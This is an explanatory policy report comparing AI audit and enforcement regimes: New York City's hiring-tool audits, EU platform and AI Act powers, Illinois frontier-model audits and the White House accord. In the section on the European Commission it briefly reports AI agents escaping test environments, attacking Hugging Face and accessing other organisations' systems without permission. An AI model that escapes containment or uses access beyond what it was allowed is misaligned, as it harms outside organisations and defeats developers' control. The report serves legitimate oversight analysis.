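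METR would have needed more than money to get the transcripts, a wider scope or the final say over redactions. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blames OpenAI's terms rather than the investigators. The commenter wants investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes, and would make such access compulsory for serious incidents if companies refuse. With a legal right of access, an investigator could publish an unwelcome finding without risking being shut out of the next investigation.

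## What happens after an audit report

An auditor usually delivers its report to the company that hired it. What the company must do next depends on where it operates and which rules apply:

| | New York hiring audits | EU platform audits | Illinois frontier audits | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator receives | Nothing automatically | The full report | A redacted copy | Nothing automatically |
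| What the public sees | A summary with selection rates and impact ratios | The report without its confidential parts | A summary and a redacted copy | Whatever the company chooses to publish |
| Whether the company must respond | No | Yes, within a month, unless the opinion is positive | No | A board committee should make sure that the company fixes problems |
| Largest penalty | $1,500 per violation per day | 6% of worldwide turnover | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | None |

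The EU's Digital Services Act lets a platform remove confidential information from the audit report it publishes, but the platform must send the complete report to the European Commission and to the regulator in its home country. Illinois lets developers redact even the copy they send to the state, where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it.

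Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's safety filter misses requests written in code, and that managers refused to give the safety team two more weeks for testing. The developer could reasonably redact the first finding, because attackers could use it. None of the permitted reasons for redaction seems to cover the second. But if the developer redacts both and labels them "cybersecurity", officials who read the report will find it hard to tell that anything is wrong.

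The Act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently thought officials might obtain some. But it doesn't explicitly let officials demand one. The attorney general could presumably get the full report during a lawsuit, since developers must keep it for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but would struggle to find enough in the redacted version to justify suing.

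Unlike online platforms in Europe, Illinois developers also do not have to adopt an auditor's recommendations or explain why they rejected them. But a developer that fails to follow its own frontier AI framework violates the Act, so the attorney general can act on a report that describes such a failure.

### Published audits in New York

Researchers have checked whether employers publish their audits under New York City's hiring law. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for audits from 391 employers in autumn 2023, about four months after enforcement began. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list of 511, most of which had hired Cornell graduates. After an hour of training, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a job applicant might. They also looked for the notices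 that employers must give applicants about the software. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring in New York City at the time | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not hiring there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

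These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer may have published nothing because it does not use such software, has never heard of the law or is still looking for an auditor. It may also have decided not to publish an audit it has, sent its notices by email, or put its audit where the students could not find it.

Or the employer may have concluded that the law does not apply to it. An employer needs an audit only if it gives the software's score more weight than any other criterion, so two employers can use the same software and only one of them need an audit. Outsiders can't see how an employer weighs the score, and they have no formal way under the law to challenge the employer's conclusion. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that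 the law did not cover its tool.

The researchers call this "null compliance": nobody outside a company can tell whether it was legally allowed not to publish an audit. The 14 published audits would mean 70% compliance if the law applied to only 20 of the 267 employers hiring in New York, but 10% if it applied to 140. The researchers could not tell how many employers the law covered, and a larger sample would not have helped.

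The published audits were also surprisingly favourable. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the level that US agencies have generally treated as a warning sign. The tools may have been that even-handed, but *Null Compliance* cites interviews in which audit firm staff said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several audit firms had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took its report down before the study began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. This doesn't prove that employers hid bad results, but the average of the published ratios probably overstates how even-handed the tools in use are.

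Applicants may not find the audits that exist. The students clicked through an average of 19 pages in search of an audit, and only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits were audits. The sample consisted of employers that recruit at Cornell, which mostly offer professional jobs, so the results may not apply to warehouses or restaurants. Some employers may also have published audits later.

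The law seems to have changed what some employers do. One told the researchers that it uses hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers had avoided the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. Whether applicants benefit depends on how biased the human recruiters are, and no one is required to audit the recruiters.

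### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of New York City's first two years of enforcing its AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective".

The city's consumer department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which has the expertise to judge a statistical report.

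The department relied mainly on public complaints, so the Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 helpline. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. Applicants also can't easily complain about software they don't know an employer used.

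The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, track complaints, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to fully investigate the potential problems the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells help with these audits, advise employers to expect stricter enforcement anyway.

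The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits, so the city's review almost entirely missed employers that published nothing. An employer with a bad result had good reason not to publish it, because a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more than the fine for staying silent. At $1,500 a day, one violation costs at most $547,500 a year, although the law leaves unclear whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job advert.

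### Penalties in Illinois

From 2028, a large frontier developer in Illinois can incur a penalty by:

- failing to have an audit;
- failing to publish or send a required document;
- failing to report a serious incident;
- making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith;
- breaking its own framework.

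The penalty under Illinois's law depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's law on frontier developers has the same maximums, and California's maximum is $1 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Only the Illinois attorney general can sue for these penalties. Victims of a violation cannot sue under the Act, even if the attorney general decides not to, but they keep any rights they have under other laws. The state's emergency management agency can impose smaller penalties itself, but only for problems with a developer's annual disclosure statement and fee. The penalty for a missing statement is $1,000 a day.

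The maximum penalties are small even for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold for compulsory audits, and they do not rise with revenue, unlike the fines in the EU's AI Act:

| Annual revenue | Illinois, first violation | Illinois, each later violation | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 5 billion | 0.02% | 0.06% | 3% |
| 20 billion | 0.005% | 0.015% | 3% |

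A developer that considered only the penalty might skip the audit. The lowest grade of frontier audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, so skipping it would save money unless the developer expected at least a 30% to 60% chance of paying the full $1 million. Continuous auditing, at $5 million a year, would cost more than even the maximum penalty for a repeat violation. This calculation may slightly understate the penalty, because a developer without an audit also has no report to publish, and the attorney general could try to count that as a second violation. Most developers would also worry about bad publicity and customers who expect an audit.

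The law penalizes developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that writes strict, specific rules has more ways to break them than one that writes vague rules.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission can act against a frontier developer without waiting for an auditor's report. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and if those are not enough to establish compliance, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a developer can be fined for refusing access or supplying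 false information alone.

The power to restrict a model probably matters more than the fines. A company with €20 billion in revenue could afford a €600 million fine, but losing the European market would cost it much more. The Illinois Act does not let the state test a model or take one off the market.

The Commission's first cases are likely to involve models that escaped from tests. Besides the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, The Next Web, 2026). Bloomberg reported on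 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents. If they are right, the Commission may be unable to punish a developer for what an unreleased model does, even if the model damages another company's computers. The Illinois Act is clearer on this point, because it requires a developer's framework to cover risks from models used inside the company.

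### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, although the White House's later statements list SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord is two pages long. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It then sets out four layers of controls and audits, without dates. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on the first deadlines:

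| Layer | What the companies committed to | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and how they behave, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent them from hacking other systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
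| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the people responsible for the other three layers and make sure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the accord. Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump told reporters AI firms should police themselves. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its commitments into law.

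Under the accord, the external auditor reports to the board committee. This is better than reporting to the managers whose work is being audited, since an independent director has less reason to hide a bad finding. But the four layers do not require the company to show the report to the government or the public. The committee may also first meet before the audit is finished, in which case the directors may have to rely mostly on what the company's own staff tell them. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month before the committee's target date, and even the lowest grade of frontier audit takes a few weeks to a few months.

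The White House announced the deadlines without naming any auditors. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". OpenAI had already signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Those assessors might satisfy the accord, because it allows an "evaluator" as well as an auditor. That wording could also let a company hire a firm that tests one model for dangerous abilities without examining how the company runs its controls.

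A company could still get into legal trouble over the accord if it lied about complying. Customers or investors might be able to sue it for deception if it told them that an outside auditor had approved its controls when none had. A company that missed the deadline but made no such claim would face much less legal risk.

### How an audit can help or harm a company in court

As with audits under California's SB 813, a report can help a developer show that it took reasonable care, or help a victim show that the developer ignored a warning. How much it helps the developer depends on what the auditor examined.

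Suppose criminals use a frontier model to break into a bank's computers, and the bank sues the developer for negligence. An auditor under the Illinois Act might have confirmed that the developer followed its framework, but if the framework hardly mentioned cyberattacks, the bank could argue that following it was not enough.

Publishing a New York bias audit can increase an employer's legal risk. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination normally has no figures on how the software treated other people. If the employer publishes an impact ratio of 0.67 for women, a rejected woman's lawyer can use it as a starting point for a case. *Null Compliance* explains that the federal regulator for employment discrimination would usually have to pursue a complaint to get such figures, and that no federal body has offered employers protection for publishing them.

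A good impact ratio does not protect the employer against every claim. In 2023 the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled its first case about biased hiring software, which had automatically rejected older applicants. A New York audit could have given that software perfect scores, because those audits do not test for age bias.

Employers can reduce the risk by first asking their lawyers to arrange a private check. DLA Piper recommends a "privileged" review of existing audits, meaning one covered by the rule that lets clients withhold confidential legal advice from an opponent. An employer can use the review to find and fix a biased tool before the public audit, which benefits applicants if the fix works. But the same confidentiality lets an employer learn that its tool is biased and keep using it, with less risk that anyone will discover the warning.

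### False comfort and useful evidence

A weak audit can do harm if people trust it too much. Suppose 10 of 100 suppliers sell hiring software with a serious fault. A thorough audit that catches 60% of such faults would clear 94 suppliers, 4 of which (about 4%) would still have the fault. A weak audit that catches only 10% would clear 99 suppliers, 9 of which (about 9%) would have it. An employer that chooses a supplier cleared by the weak audit is hardly any safer than one that picks at random and faces a 10% risk.

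The audit may even leave the employer worse off. If the employer ran its own test and caught half the faults, its risk after a clean result would be about 5% (5 of the remaining 95). If it cancels this test because the supplier has a clean audit report, its risk is 9% instead.

Legislators could make the same mistake and put off stronger measures because they believe the White House accord or the Illinois audit has dealt with frontier risks. There is no good evidence yet of how often this happens.

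Defenders of weakly enforced audits can reply that a published report is useful even when the regulator ignores it. Because employers had put their audits online, the Comptroller could identify problems that New York City had missed, and the Cornell researchers could count the impact ratios. If the law had required employers to keep their audits private, the city's finding of a single problem might have gone unchallenged.

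Investors and insurers can use reports too. If a report shows that nobody at a developer has the power to stop a training run, an insurer can charge the developer more, whether or not the attorney general acts. Investors may have grounds to sue a developer that assures them its controls are sound after an auditor has told it otherwise.

Employees can also contradict specific claims in a published report. An engineer may know, for example, that the model the auditor tested was not the one the company released. Illinois bars developers from retaliating against staff who manage the risk of serious incidents for reporting violations of the Act to the authorities, and from using contracts to silence them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting problems, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and share employees' reports with directors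 every quarter. Other employees don't have these protections, but may be able to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The protections also don't seem to cover the auditor's staff, who may be the first to see that a developer's redactions are hiding something.

This defence works only if companies publish honest reports, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives them a reason not to. Legislators could protect companies from being sued over what they publish, but then applicants would lose some of the evidence they need. Legislators could instead make it harder for companies to publish nothing. For example, New York City could require every employer that uses hiring software to file either an audit or a signed explanation of why it does not need one. The city could check a random sample of the explanations, and an employee who knew that one was false would have a specific false statement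 to report.
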